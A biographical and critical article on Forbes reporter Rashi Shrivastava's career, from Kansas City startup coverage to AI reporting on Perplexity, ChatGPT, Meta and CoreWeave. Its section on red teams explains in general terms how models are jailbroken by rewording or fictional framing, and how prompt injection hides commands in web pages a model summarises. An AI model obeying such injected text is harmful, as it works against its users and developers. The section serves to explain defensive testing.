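# Rashi Shrivastava: career as a Forbes staff writer covering artificial intelligence

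## Education and early reporting in Missouri

Rashi Shrivastava is a staff writer at the business magazine Forbes, where she covers technology and artificial intelligence (AI) and has written its AI newsletter, The Prompt. Before Forbes, she studied and reported in Missouri, where she wrote mostly about small companies in Kansas City.

A byline is the line that names the author of a published article. Most bylines are dated, so a reporter's bylines show where they worked and when. The Forbes website publishes articles by staff writers, whom Forbes employs as journalists, and by outside contributors, so a byline there does not by itself show who employs the writer. A beat is the subject a reporter is assigned to cover regularly, such as the courts, the schools or, in Shrivastava's case, AI.

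### Education

Shrivastava was a graduate student in magazine journalism at the University of Missouri, according to her undated biography at Nieman Storyboard, a narrative journalism site run by Harvard's Nieman Foundation. The biography also lists her as a contributing writer for Vox Magazine and a reporter for Missouri Business Alert. The same description of her as a graduate student appears at the end of an article she published on the site on March 2, 2021, so she was presumably still enrolled around then.

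The biography does not give her first degree or graduation year, and neither do her author pages at Startland News, the Kansas City publication where her earliest traceable bylines appear.

### Startland News and Missouri Business Alert

Startland News covers startups and the people who found and fund them. Shrivastava's author pages there list 26 stories, from *Competitive scoring for medical marijuana licenses pit startups against time* (2019), dated June 6, to *Check in* (2019), dated November 2. Events in the stories fit those dates. For example, she wrote *Startup advocates to next mayor* (2019), about the Kansas City mayoral election, three days before voters chose between Jolie Justus and Quinton Lucas that June.

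At least eight of the 26 stories, including the first and the last, end with a credit to a collaboration between Startland News and Missouri Business Alert, a digital business publication that launched in January 2012. Professionals manage Missouri Business Alert and students of the Missouri School of Journalism staff it, according to KBIA, the university's public radio station. EQ STL, a St. Louis site, lists the publication as belonging to the school. If Shrivastava was writing for Missouri Business Alert by June 2019, as the credits suggest, she was probably already a Missouri journalism student that summer, though she may not have begun her graduate course.

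Shrivastava covered local startups for Startland News. *Recent Stories by Rashi Shrivastava*, a listing on its site, includes stories on a mobile tire service, a nonprofit that finances water supplies and a report on the region's technology industry. Another Startland News listing includes stories on a pair of illustrators, a freight broker and a shortage of laboratory space for biotechnology firms. One story, about a speaking tour called Women2Women, carries an editor's note saying that the tour's organisers sponsored the story and Startland produced it independently. AI appears in only one of the 26 headlines, and it came up in her reporting when a founder was selling an AI product.

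Most of the stories start with a founder who has a problem and a product. How much they establish depends on who else Shrivastava interviewed. Her first, on medical marijuana, is a simple example of this approach. Missouri had received 526 early applications for an expected 338 licences, and a law firm in Springfield had published a guide for applicants. Three of the four people she quoted had helped produce the guide or worked for the firm, but Shrivastava told readers that the guide served to market the firm.

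For her 2019 story *Food delivery giants are eating up restaurant profits*, Shrivastava interviewed staff at two startups that offered an alternative to the large delivery companies, and three people who ran restaurants. Vincent Son, the owner of a Chinese restaurant, used five delivery services and said he was making no money on them. Restaurant margins are often below 5 percent, while companies such as Uber Eats and Grubhub took a commission of about 30 percent on each order.

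Menufy, a startup based in a Kansas City suburb, built ordering websites for restaurants and had negotiated a delivery commission of about 12 percent with DoorDash. It added a fee of $1.50 per order, which the restaurant could absorb or pass on to the customer. ChowNow, a Los Angeles startup, charged a flat $99 to $150 a month. On a $20 order, a 30 percent commission is $6, while Menufy's arrangement costs the restaurant $3.90 if it absorbs the fee. A 5 percent margin is $1. By these figures, Menufy reduced the loss on a delivered meal but may not have eliminated it, though the article does not make this comparison.

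Two of the three restaurants were Menufy customers, and the piece quotes no one from Uber Eats or Grubhub. The claim that delivery deals were putting independent restaurants out of business comes from Son, and the piece gives no example of a restaurant that had closed. The third restaurant manager, Jeff Brack of Classic Cup Cafe, gave a more useful account of why owners kept their delivery deals, saying restaurants had come to treat delivery as marketing rather than a source of revenue.

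*You'll soon have 20+ smart devices in your home* (2019) is a question-and-answer interview about data collection by household devices. It features Scott Ford, then chief executive of Pepper IoT, a Kansas City company that sold a software platform to makers of internet-connected devices. Ford said people in technology circles had five or six such devices and would have more than 20 within a few years. He thought large brands such as LG and Samsung protected their customers but made up perhaps 20 percent of what shops sold. The rest, he said, most likely ran on platforms abroad that sent data "to who knows where".

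Ford's company sold the remedy for the problem he described, and he said so in the interview. Shrivastava's introduction also disclosed that the investment arm of Evergy, the local electricity company, had a stake in Pepper. The piece includes no independent check of the 20 and 80 percent figures and names no device that had sent data somewhere it should not. When asked about the balance between security and convenience, Ford discussed only security, and the next question was on another subject.

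The patent story is the most balanced of the group because the people in it disagree. Sickweather, a startup that forecast the spread of illness from crowdsourced reports, spent eight years and more than $100,000 getting a patent. Its chief executive, Graham Dodge, told Startland News that investors had asked about intellectual property protection. The examiner repeatedly rejected the application, and each round of replies through lawyers added to the cost. Dodge still thought the patent was worth having, though its value was not yet clear.

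Shrivastava set three other views beside his:

- Claudia Recchi, a founder of the education startup EdSights, thought a software patent counterproductive. Publishing the method makes it easier for a competitor to copy with a small change.
- Max Younger, who had redesigned the crutch so that it supports the elbow instead of the armpit, said he could not have entered his market without a patent. Physical products need heavy investment before the first sale.
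- Jennifer Bailey, a patent attorney, compared filing to gambling. She put the usual cost of an application at $10,000 to $20,000 and explained it by the 40 or more hours a specialist lawyer needs to draft one.

The story draws a useful distinction between software and hardware and suggests that Sickweather's costs were far from typical. The author page lists the story as Shrivastava's, but Startland News' *Erise IP* page, which collects articles mentioning Bailey's firm, credits it to Tommy Felts of Startland and dates it July 16, 2019. The author page is more likely to be right, because the story ends with the Missouri Business Alert credit found on her other work.

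In September, *Show Me Jobs report* (2019) covered a study of Missouri employment by MOSourceLink, a nonprofit that supports entrepreneurs. Using federal employment data, MOSourceLink found that startups, which it defined as first-time employers with fewer than 20 employees, had created more than 44,000 jobs in the state in 2018, nearly 80 percent of all new jobs there. Over four years, startups had created more than 190,000 jobs. New technology firms accounted for only about 2,000 of the 2018 jobs, though technology firms paid about $50,000 more than the state's average wage.

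Shrivastava's article leaves out that the 80 percent figure is a share of gross job creation, which counts every job added without subtracting the jobs lost when firms shrink or close. Nicklaus stated this in *Study on startup jobs should be wakeup call for Missouri*, a newspaper column about the same study, and added that the state's net gain for the year was just 11,200 jobs. Young firms will always look large on the gross measure because a new firm's entire payroll counts as new jobs. The only person Shrivastava quoted worked for MOSourceLink.

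### The GoGetter story

The clearest early example of Shrivastava's writing about AI is *KC-tested GoGetter uses AI to bring back human interaction in hiring talent*, published on October 23, 2019. It concerns Naga Rayapati, who had worked for two years as a software contractor at Cerner, a health technology company. He said more than 40 percent of his pay went to preferred vendors, the intermediaries between contractors and the companies using their labour. A manager who wanted to hire a contractor permanently might not know which firms had a claim in the arrangement.

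Rayapati's answer was GoGetter, an online marketplace where contractors and hiring managers could deal with each other directly. He had created it in 2016, tested it in Rolla, Missouri, and then in Kansas City, and raised about half a million dollars. The software filled in a contractor's profile from their résumé, then suggested companies by what Rayapati called collaborative filtering. That term usually means recommending things to a person based on what similar people chose. Shrivastava described suggestions based on the contractor's own experience and preferences, which is a different technique, so it is hard to tell from the article what GoGetter had built.

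GoGetter also used machine learning to predict hourly wages, and face recognition, together with what Rayapati called a diversity index, to show contractors how diverse a company's board was. The face recognition work had led to a second company, Guise.ai, which offered marketing firms software to recognise gender and ethnicity from faces. Rayapati raised the problem of bias himself, citing Google Photos' labelling of people of colour as gorillas. He said GoGetter dealt with bias by using diverse data and a diverse team of engineers, and that its results were more accurate than those of some established competitors.

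Shrivastava attributed all these claims but tested none of them in the article. She quoted two people, Rayapati and Jennifer Brown, a consultant for GoGetter. A contractor who had found work through the site could have said whether it paid better, and a staffing agency could have responded to the charge about fees. Shrivastava reported that 20,000 contractors had signed up, but not how many got a job. She included no error rates for the face recognition, and she repeated the claim that the software could detect "non-traditional genders" without questioning how a face could reveal them.

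The headline describes hiring "minus the middleman", but GoGetter was still a middleman, though a cheaper one, because it took 20 percent of a contractor's salary. If both percentages apply to the same pay, a contractor billed at $100 an hour would have kept under $60 before and $80 through GoGetter. That would be a large improvement, but a founder has every reason to present such figures favorably. Short profiles like this are common in startup coverage, and a student reporter had little means of auditing an algorithm. Still, the claims about accuracy and bias most needed comment from someone outside the company.

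### Vox Magazine and Nieman Storyboard

As a graduate student, Shrivastava contributed to Vox Magazine, a city magazine in Columbia, Missouri, that is unrelated to the national news site Vox. It covers local news and culture, according to KBIA's *Vox Magazine's March "Behind the Issue"* (2022). The masthead of Vox Magazine (2023) lists the Columbia Missourian as its publisher, and Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, identifies both publications as the School of Journalism's. Shrivastava's biography does not list her articles for the magazine, and their subjects are unknown.

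Shrivastava interviewed Ellen Barry of The New York Times for the Nieman Storyboard article *Pulitzer winner Ellen Barry solved a mystery, then questioned the mysteries of truth* (2021). They discussed Barry's "The Jungle Prince of Delhi", a finalist for the 2020 Pulitzer Prize in feature writing. The 7,600-word story is about a family who lived in a ruined palace in Delhi and claimed descent from the rulers of Oudh, a kingdom annexed by the British. For decades the family had received foreign correspondents and turned Indian journalists away. Barry doubted the claim and spent 18 months investigating it.

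Much of the article is about technique. Barry disliked writing about herself but used the first person because the evidence was incomplete. Many records had disappeared in the Partition of 1947, the division of British India into India and Pakistan, and most of the people who knew the facts were dead. Describing her search let her show readers how she had learned what she reported and how her view changed. She typed up scenes from memory as soon as she could and kept a binder of details and quotations to draw on. She had the most trouble with the historical passages because each one slowed the story and risked losing the reader.

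Barry's relationship with her main source was harder to handle. Prince Cyrus, the last of the family in the palace, had hidden his sister's death from her for months. He once asked Barry to kiss him on the cheek because no one had kissed him in ten years. She included the request in the story only after a long debate with her editor. Shrivastava admired the story for breaking down the wall between journalist and subject. She did not ask how such closeness affects a reporter's judgment, or what a lonely man could be said to have agreed to.

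Shrivastava did consider whether the truth was worth finding. Barry told her that the ending "sort of fogs the importance" of whether the family's story was true, because the story had mattered to people either way. Shrivastava agreed, concluding that the family's royal blood mattered less than the reverence people in the city felt for them. This is an odd conclusion to draw from an investigation. Readers can decide that the facts matter less than the legend only because Barry established the facts by tracing documents and distant relatives across several countries instead of relying on the family's word.

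## Joining Forbes, the move to AI and The Prompt

Shrivastava's earliest traceable Forbes byline dates from about August 1, 2021, though she may have joined earlier. Nieman Reports' *Rashi Shrivastava*, an undated biography from her student days, lists her Missouri work but not Forbes, so she probably joined after it appeared. Her first job title at Forbes is not known.

Over the next two years she went from covering a health startup and a fiction platform to covering ChatGPT and the security of AI models. No announcement of a new beat is known, so only the dates of her stories show when the change happened. A likely reason for it is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after her Wattpad investigation and five months before her story on AI and freelancers.

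### Rey and virtual-reality therapy

The 2021 story was about Rey, a mental health company that had just raised $10 million. Rey had launched that April and combined cognitive behavioural therapy, talk therapy and medication with tools such as virtual reality (VR), according to Auganix's *Telehealth company Rey to absorb Oxford VR* (2021). Its VR treatments came from OxfordVR, an Oxford University spin-out.

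Rey said its series A, an early round of venture capital, totaled $26 million, but $16 million of that had closed the year before, according to Built In's *Rey Brings in $10M to Expand Mental Health Through VR, Teletherapy*. Rey did not exist under that name in 2020, so the earlier money presumably went to OxfordVR. Venture investment in mental health rose nearly 73 percent between the first quarters of 2020 and 2021, and Rey was one of many companies that benefited. As a young company with a product and new funding, Rey was similar to the subjects of Shrivastava's Kansas City work.

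Global University Venturing's *Daily deal net July 30 2021* (2021) credits the funding news to Forbes without naming the reporter. If the source was Shrivastava's story, she was writing for Forbes by July 30, slightly earlier than the byline date suggests.

Gopalakrishna of Rey told Built In that the company used "clinically validated technology". Evidence that a VR treatment works would not by itself show that Rey's combination of treatments worked better than ordinary therapy. According to Oxford University's Department of Psychiatry, OxfordVR later joined BehaVR, an American company, in a $13 million merger and continued its work under the BehaVR name. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had given OxfordVR's gameChange product a Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up review but is not approval for sale.

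### The Wattpad investigation

In September 2022 Forbes published Shrivastava's investigation of Wattpad, an app and website where anyone can publish fiction in chapters, and readers can comment on the stories and follow the writers. She reported that weak moderation and age checks exposed teenage users to predators.

The child-safety group Protect Young Eyes reviews the app for parents in *Wattpad*. It writes that Forbes featured the group in an article, presumably Shrivastava's, about problems on Wattpad, and that the company made changes shortly afterwards.

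The review also explains how the safeguards could fail. Wattpad relied on authors to mark their own stories as mature, and many did not. When the reviewer published gibberish as a test, there was a field for tags but no option to mark it as mature. Wattpad hid stories marked as mature from younger users, but a child could see them by registering with a false birth date. One of the first four results in a search for "family" was a story with a warning of strong sexual content.

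These tests are undated, so they may predate Wattpad's changes. They also concern what children could read, which is a different danger from an adult contacting a child. Protect Young Eyes rates the risk from predators on the app as low, though it still advises against Wattpad for anyone under 17.

In an undated notice, Wattpad listed safety measures and promised a new age verification system for early 2023, so the notice probably dates from late 2022. The company said it would use AI to detect private messages that suggested sexual content or grooming of children, and would look for ways to limit unsolicited messages. Its staff were blocking more search terms and tags, and had removed hundreds of stories, with thousands more to follow. Some of the stories the new rules covered had served as sexual chatrooms.

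The notice supports the main criticisms. Wattpad acknowledged that its limits on mature content applied to under-17s "who have correctly registered their age", so a teenager who lied about their age could get past them. The company also said it removed violations without debate, but the thousands of stories still awaiting removal suggest it had missed many.

It is less clear that the Forbes story caused the changes. They came after it, and Protect Young Eyes implies a connection, but the group has an interest in the success of an article that featured it. Wattpad does not mention Forbes in the notice and may already have been planning some of the work. It also does not say how many predators or underage users it had found, so readers cannot tell from the notice how large the problem was.

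### ChatGPT and freelance work

By April 2023 Shrivastava was reporting on AI directly. Her story *'I've Never Hired A Writer Better Than ChatGPT'* examined the chatbot's effect on Upwork and Fiverr, two websites where clients hire freelancers. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *ChatGPT* (2023), she described freelancers "in panic of losing their jobs" and clients frustrated with AI-written work. She also noted that the platforms could lose revenue if clients posted fewer jobs.

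A business consultant who posted two jobs on Upwork received 300 applications and believed that ChatGPT had written more than 200 of them, according to The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs*, which credits Forbes for the account. He had also once hired a writer whose work showed no knowledge of anything after 2021, the year ChatGPT's training data then ended.

The figure of 200 is one client's guess. Job applications often resemble each other, and readers cannot reliably identify AI text by its style. The missing knowledge of the previous two years is better evidence, because a human writer would normally have some, but it concerns only one person. The account does show why clients and freelancers ended up in disputes, since clients usually could not prove their suspicion that a writer had used ChatGPT, and honest writers had no easy way to show that they hadn't.

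Some freelancers offered lower rates for work done with ChatGPT, and one started a service to clean up poor AI-generated text. Mind Matters reported that Fiverr welcomed AI, though many of its customers did not want it.

Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023), published the same month, described revised contract terms that let freelancers use any tool, including generative AI, unless the client expressly prohibited it. A client who had set no restriction could therefore object to bad work but had little ground for objecting to the use of AI itself. The change clarified responsibilities but did not help clients find out whether a freelancer had broken a restriction.

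Later research supports Shrivastava's suggestion that clients would post fewer jobs, though the size of the effect varies:

- The researchers Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork shortly after ChatGPT's release. Writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, according to WashU Olin's *Study* (2023).
- A separate team examined about 2 million online job listings from 61 countries, posted between July 2021 and July 2023. Demand fell by 30 percent for writers and 20 percent for coders after ChatGPT's release, as The Hustle reported.

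Hui, Reshef and Zhou measured the work freelancers got on one platform, Upwork, while the larger fall is in jobs advertised across many countries. Earnings on Upwork fell by more than the number of jobs, which implies that writers earned about 3 percent less per job on average. Pay in the listings rose slightly. Xinrong Zhu, a researcher on the listings study, suggested that AI was mainly replacing short, simple jobs. Neither result shows whether the platforms lost revenue, which was the other part of Shrivastava's point.

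### Red teams

In September 2023 Shrivastava interviewed the leaders of AI red teams at Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Meta about how they attack their own companies' systems to find weaknesses that can then be fixed. The US military used the term "red team" for the side that played the enemy in Cold War exercises.

The timing was good. A month earlier, more than 2,500 hackers had attacked AI systems at DEF CON, an annual security conference, according to Stanford HAI's *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023). The models came from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Nvidia's *Strength in Numbers*. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentions red teaming eight times and describes it as structured testing for flaws, often in a controlled setting and together with the developer.

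Large companies mostly use their own staff to attack their models. Microsoft's AI red team dates from 2018 and tests models on Azure, the company's cloud service, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. OpenAI hired outside researchers. Employees know the system and can test it before release, while outsiders are more likely to try something the developer has not thought of.

Google's team tried to make models give harmful or biased answers, reveal their training data or produce other unintended output. Contestants at DEF CON could also try prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text that overrides the developer's instructions, for example by hiding a command in a web page that the model will later summarise. A conventional security team looks for ways to break into a computer, but an AI red team also has to consider what the model might tell an ordinary user.

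When a red team finds a flaw, it records the prompt that caused the failure and passes it to the developers. They can train the model to respond differently, add a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, or restrict the data and tools the model can reach. The red team then attacks again to check that the repair works and has not caused a new problem. The organisers of the DEF CON contest planned to give researchers the prompts and answers in September 2023 but not to publish them until August 2024. Such a delay gives developers time to fix a flaw before more people can copy the attack.

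Some flaws in language models are hard to fix because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from individual lines of code that an engineer can correct, as is often possible in ordinary software. A model trained to refuse a dangerous request may still answer it when it is reworded, translated or made part of a story. Training the model to refuse more broadly makes it refuse harmless questions too. Prompt injection is especially hard to fix because the model receives instructions and documents together as text and cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should follow.

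The four leaders Shrivastava interviewed knew how the work was done, but they were employees describing their own companies' safety measures and had good reasons not to discuss serious unfixed flaws. Such interviews can explain the method well, but a reader would need test results or an outside evaluator to judge how safe the models were.

### The Prompt

The Prompt, Forbes's AI newsletter, probably began after mid-April 2024. *The Atlantic’s Karen Hao Has A Big Idea* (2024), a page from SWMS, a media-tracking service for technology publicists, includes a notice that "The Prompt" was not out yet but that readers could sign up. The notice does not name Forbes, but SWMS groups it with news of the magazine in *A Forbes Within Forbes*. The date of the first issue and the full list of the newsletter's writers are not known.

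Forbes already covered AI extensively, with much of the work done by outside contributors. SWMS counted 66 contributors published in its AI, cloud and enterprise technology sections over about six weeks. The SWMS guide to Forbes staff covered 45 reporters and editors across the magazine. SWMS also found that Forbes had reportedly asked contributors to be clearer about their conflicts of interest. A newsletter by a staff writer gave readers a regular source of AI news from the magazine's own newsroom.

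Two issues from 2025 show the range of companies the newsletter covers. One covered Manifest AI, a startup working on model memory. A language model can use only a limited amount of text at a time, so it may lose track of the start of a long conversation or document. In the most common design, the model compares each piece of text with the others, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A method that needs less computation would let a model work with much longer text, though it might not use that text well.

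The other issue covered Accordance, which makes AI for accountants and had raised $13 million. The funding shows that investors expected accountants to buy the product, but it is not evidence of the product's accuracy, which matters because a plausible mistake can end up in a tax return. Manifest AI, by contrast, was working on a limit of the models themselves. Shrivastava also covered larger companies such as Meta, Perplexity and CoreWeave, but startups remained one of her main subjects, as they had been in Kansas City.

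### Her position since 2025

Shrivastava's position as a staff writer, her AI beat and her work on The Prompt are documented up to October 2025, the month of her latest dated profile. Any changes since then are not known.

Forbes also hired another AI reporter that month, Anna Tong, previously a technology correspondent at Reuters, to work from its San Francisco bureau (Roush, 2025, *Forbes hires Tong to cover artificial intelligence*). Tong said she wanted to tell "deeper stories" about the entrepreneurs and companies behind AI. These subjects overlap with Shrivastava's, but the appointment is not evidence that Shrivastava's role changed, because a magazine can have several reporters on one beat.

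## Reporting on AI companies since 2024

In June 2024 Shrivastava worked on two stories about Perplexity, an AI search engine that answers questions in generated text and cites web pages as sources. In the first, Shrivastava and Sarah Emerson reported that Perplexity was reusing news outlets' work with little attribution. In the second, Shrivastava reported that Perplexity's answers cited pages that AI had written.

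Her 2025 stories dealt more with how AI companies hire, borrow and raise money.

### Perplexity Pages

Perplexity had recently launched Perplexity Pages, a feature that presents information about a topic as an article. Emerson and Shrivastava reported that some of these pages closely followed articles by Forbes and other outlets. The pages did not name the outlets in the text. They linked to the outlets through "small, easy-to-miss logos", according to GZERO Media's *Search engines sing the AI blues*, which summarised the Forbes report.

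One page on Perplexity's site, which received nearly 18,000 views, drew on a Forbes investigation of a secret drone project led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Another drew on a story about TikTok and hacking. Emily Baker-White, a Forbes reporter, wrote on X that company insiders had supplied the information for this kind of reporting and that AI could not do the same work.

The Schmidt page had "similar wording" to the Forbes story and did not cite Forbes, according to the Associated Press (AP) report *Jeff Bezos-backed Perplexity AI wants to upend search business* (O'Brien, 2024). The similar wording and the missing credit are separate complaints. US copyright law protects the way a journalist expresses facts but not the facts themselves, so a summary in new words may be lawful even if it gives no credit, though most journalists would still object to it.

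Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, replied on X that the feature had "rough edges" and would improve. He told the AP that Perplexity had "never ripped off content from anybody" and did not train its engine on other people's content. Forbes had complained about an article Perplexity published, not about training. Srinivas also called Perplexity an aggregator that gave the right attribution. He acknowledged that Forbes wanted sources to be more prominent and said the company had made that change the same day.

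Randall Lane, Forbes's chief content officer, thought the change was inadequate. In a column excerpted by Roush (2024) in *When your business news content gets stolen by AI*, he wrote that Perplexity had highlighted its sources more clearly and added sources for images, but had not credited Forbes in the text, removed the page or apologised. The two men broadly agreed about what Perplexity had changed but disagreed about whether a visible link was enough.

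They also argued about traffic. Srinivas said Perplexity was Forbes's second-largest source of referrals, after Wikipedia. Lane replied that referrals, which exclude search engines and social media, made up perhaps 3 percent of Forbes's audience, and that Perplexity ranked 54th among all sources, bringing 0.014 percent of users. By Lane's figures, Perplexity supplied only about half a percent of referral traffic, surprisingly little for the second-largest referrer, so the two sides may have been measuring different things. On either measure, Forbes got little traffic in return for an exclusive story.

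Perplexity disclosed the same week that it had been seeking agreements to share advertising revenue with publishers when it cited their work. It planned to sell advertising but had not started, so publishers could not tell what a share would be worth.

### AI-written sources

Shrivastava's second story relied on a study by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero tested more than 100 prompts and found that users encountered an AI-generated source after three prompts on average, according to a passage of her story quoted by Nieman Lab.

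Perplexity uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the web for pages related to a question and gives text from them to a language model, which writes an answer with links. This helps with questions the model could not answer reliably from its training alone. But if a page is wrong, the model may repeat the error and add a citation that makes it look reliable.

In *Second-Hand Hallucinations*, GPTZero's chief executive, Tian, describes how the company tested this. His team entered a prompt in Perplexity and scanned the sources with GPTZero's browser extension. If the extension found no AI-generated page, the team clicked one of Perplexity's suggested related searches and tried again. The team then averaged the number of searches needed to find such a page.

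The prompts fell into three groups, with different results:

- Perplexity's own suggestions to new users, collected on June 9, 2024. Most led to an AI-generated source by the third search. A question about Apple Intelligence, for example, led after two related searches to a company's blog post that GPTZero rated as entirely AI-generated.
- Five travel prompts written by ChatGPT. Searches about hiking in the Alps and safaris in South Africa kept returning the same specialist websites, while two others produced an AI-generated source within three searches.
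- Five prompts about AI and technology, also written by ChatGPT. Every one produced an AI-generated source directly.

The last two groups had only ten prompts, so the total of more than 100 presumably includes the related searches. Tian does not explain how the hiking and safari searches were counted in the average. If the team never found an AI-generated source in them, leaving them out would make Perplexity look worse. People who type their own questions may also get different results from people who keep clicking on suggestions.

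The study measured how many searches it might take a user to encounter an AI-generated source on Perplexity, and the average was three. This does not mean that a third of Perplexity's sources were AI-generated, because each answer can cite several pages and one AI-generated page was enough to end the count. The study did not measure how much of Perplexity's information came from such pages.

The result also depends on the detector, which compares a text with patterns learned from human and AI writing and estimates which it resembles more. A high score is a reason to look more closely at a page, but it cannot prove who wrote the page or show whether a person checked it. The score also does not measure accuracy, since people publish plenty of false travel advice and an AI-written page can be correct.

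GPTZero claimed an accuracy of 97 percent, according to Android Authority's *Study finds Perplexity uses AI-generated content as sources, amplifying hallucinations* (2024). That figure does not give the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI. If that rate were 3 percent and humans had written every page Perplexity cited, the detector would still flag a page after about seven searches on average with five sources per answer, or about four with ten. Errors at that rate could explain part of the average of three searches, but not all of it. Tian does not give the number of pages scanned.

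Android Authority reported that Forbes checked the material with a second detector, which gave the same result. This makes an isolated error by GPTZero less likely, but it is limited confirmation because different detectors may make the same mistakes on formulaic writing.

The best example in the study is Perplexity's answer to a question about floating markets in Vietnam. It recommended one at Cai Be, which Tian says closed permanently after the Covid-19 pandemic began. GPTZero rated the source as entirely AI-generated, but the answer would have misled a traveller whoever wrote the source. Perplexity also answered a question about festivals in Kyoto using a single unverified LinkedIn article that GPTZero rated as AI-generated, which is poor sourcing even if the article is accurate.

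In response to Shrivastava's story, Dmitri Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, said the company gave websites trust scores and used its own software to detect AI-written text. He also said, correctly, that the study was not a "comprehensive evaluation" of Perplexity's sources. According to Android Authority, he did not explain how the pages GPTZero found had got past those checks. Perplexity was in a much better position than GPTZero to measure how often such pages got through.

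O'Brien found a different fault in Perplexity's Writing feature, which could generate text without searching the web. When he asked it about the lack of marijuana on Martha's Vineyard, it produced a 465-word article with fake quotations from two real people. One of them, former town official Bill Rossi, told him, "I never said that." Better sources would not have prevented this, because the model generated the false information itself. Srinivas called Writing a "minor use case" that was more prone to such errors.

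### Forbes's conflict of interest

Forbes was reporting on Perplexity, a company it accused of copying its work, and stood to gain if Perplexity gave it more credit, sent it more readers or paid for its work. Lane had publicly accused Perplexity of theft before Shrivastava's second story appeared. According to RTTNews, Forbes also sent Perplexity a legal letter asking for written assurances that it would not use Forbes's copyrighted material in future, and expected an answer within ten days.

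The conflict of interest weakens the first story less, since readers could compare the Schmidt page with the Forbes investigation. Srinivas also accepted that the sources needed to be more prominent. Whether Perplexity broke the law or behaved badly is a matter of judgment, and Forbes had a stake in the answer.

It matters more for the story about AI-written sources because readers had to rely on GPTZero's scans, and GPTZero also had an interest in the result. A finding that AI-written pages were contaminating search results would help it sell detection software. The company later announced a tool that checks whether the sources cited in a text contain AI-generated material, according to EdScoop's *New GPTZero feature checks sources for AI content to repel ‘second-hand hallucinations’*. The study could still be right, but GPTZero and Forbes both had reasons to welcome a result that looked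 bad for Perplexity, so an independent test would have been valuable.

In January 2026, GPTZero reported that research accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, cited papers that don't exist. Fortune (2026) noted that critics often fault AI detectors for false positives, but Tian argued that the citation check was different because the software searched for each cited paper. Outsiders can check this work more easily than GPTZero's earlier work because anyone can repeat the searches. Checking the claims on Perplexity's source pages would have taken longer than scanning the pages for AI-generated text, but it would have shown how often Perplexity's answers were wrong.

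### The dispute in 2026

There is no known lawsuit or settlement between Forbes and Perplexity. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) listed Forbes, Wired and the BBC among the organisations that had threatened Perplexity with legal action. News Corp's Dow Jones and the New York Post had sued, and a New York federal court had just refused to dismiss or transfer their case.

Other publishers have since taken Perplexity to court. In February 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss claims by The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). The company argued that users' queries had caused any infringing answers, without "any volitional conduct by Perplexity". US courts generally require volitional conduct, meaning a deliberate act of copying, before they hold a company directly liable for infringement.

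CNN sued Perplexity on May 28, the same day the company's head of publisher partnerships spoke about trust at an industry event, according to Digiday's *Perplexity’s new ‘trust and transparency’ pitch does little to win over publishers*. Perplexity has asked the court to narrow that case too, again arguing that it is not liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

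This defence fits the 2024 complaint less well, because Lane said Perplexity had acted like a media company and published the Schmidt story itself. If so, Perplexity could not easily blame a user's question for the article. The conflict between publishers and AI companies was still growing in November 2026, when *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) recorded new suits by American newspapers against Brave Software and by Canadian publishers against Anthropic.

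### Meta's AI group

In 2025 Shrivastava and Richard Nieva reported on staff losses and disorder in Meta's AI group. Some of their information came from former employees.

Former employees can describe decisions and arguments that a company would not discuss publicly, and they may speak more freely than current staff. But unhappy employees are more likely to leave, and those who have left cannot know first-hand what happened afterwards.

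The claim about staff losses is easier to check than the claim about disorder. A reporter can use a new employer's announcement or a professional profile to confirm that a researcher has left. Disorder is partly a matter of opinion, since a reorganisation that looks chaotic to a researcher whose project has ended may seem necessary to the manager who ordered it. Accounts from people in different teams would be better evidence of disorder than several from one team.

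The effect of departures also depends on who leaves. Training a large model requires people who know why earlier attempts failed, and much of that knowledge is never written down. A company that pays enough can hire as many people as it lost fairly quickly, but the new researchers will need time to learn its systems.

### CoreWeave

Shrivastava and Phoebe Liu (2025) profiled Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, in *The Great Compute Crapshoot*, a six-page story for the October/November issue of Forbes. CoreWeave rents out computing power from graphics processing units, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. It operated 33 data centres, and its customers included Microsoft and OpenAI.

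CoreWeave had $29 billion of debt and depended on a few large customers for its revenue. Shrivastava and Liu contrasted these risks, and concern about an AI bubble, with Intrator's optimism about expanding the business and finding more customers. They estimated his fortune at $6.7 billion, most of it presumably in CoreWeave shares, so he had a strong personal interest in investors sharing his view.

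CoreWeave borrows against its chips in roughly the following way:

1. A customer signs a contract to rent computing power for several years, usually agreeing to pay whether or not it uses all of it.
2. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and buy the chips.
3. Lenders provide the subsidiary with much of the money. The chips and the customer's future payments serve as collateral, which the lenders can claim if the subsidiary does not repay.
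4. The customer's payments cover running costs, interest and repayments. CoreWeave can use what remains.

This lets CoreWeave build much faster than it could from its own profits. Lenders will accept the arrangement if they trust the customer to pay, even if they would hesitate to lend the same amount to CoreWeave alone. But the chips used as collateral lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so CoreWeave has to pay down the loan at least as fast.

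In an invented example of the risk, a subsidiary buys $1 billion of chips, borrowing $800 million over five years at 10 percent interest. It must pay lenders about $211 million a year. If the customer pays $350 million a year and running costs are $80 million, the subsidiary has about $59 million a year left. If the customer stops paying after three years, the subsidiary still owes about $366 million. If the used chips then sell for $300 million, the lenders are $66 million short unless CoreWeave finds another customer or covers the loss.

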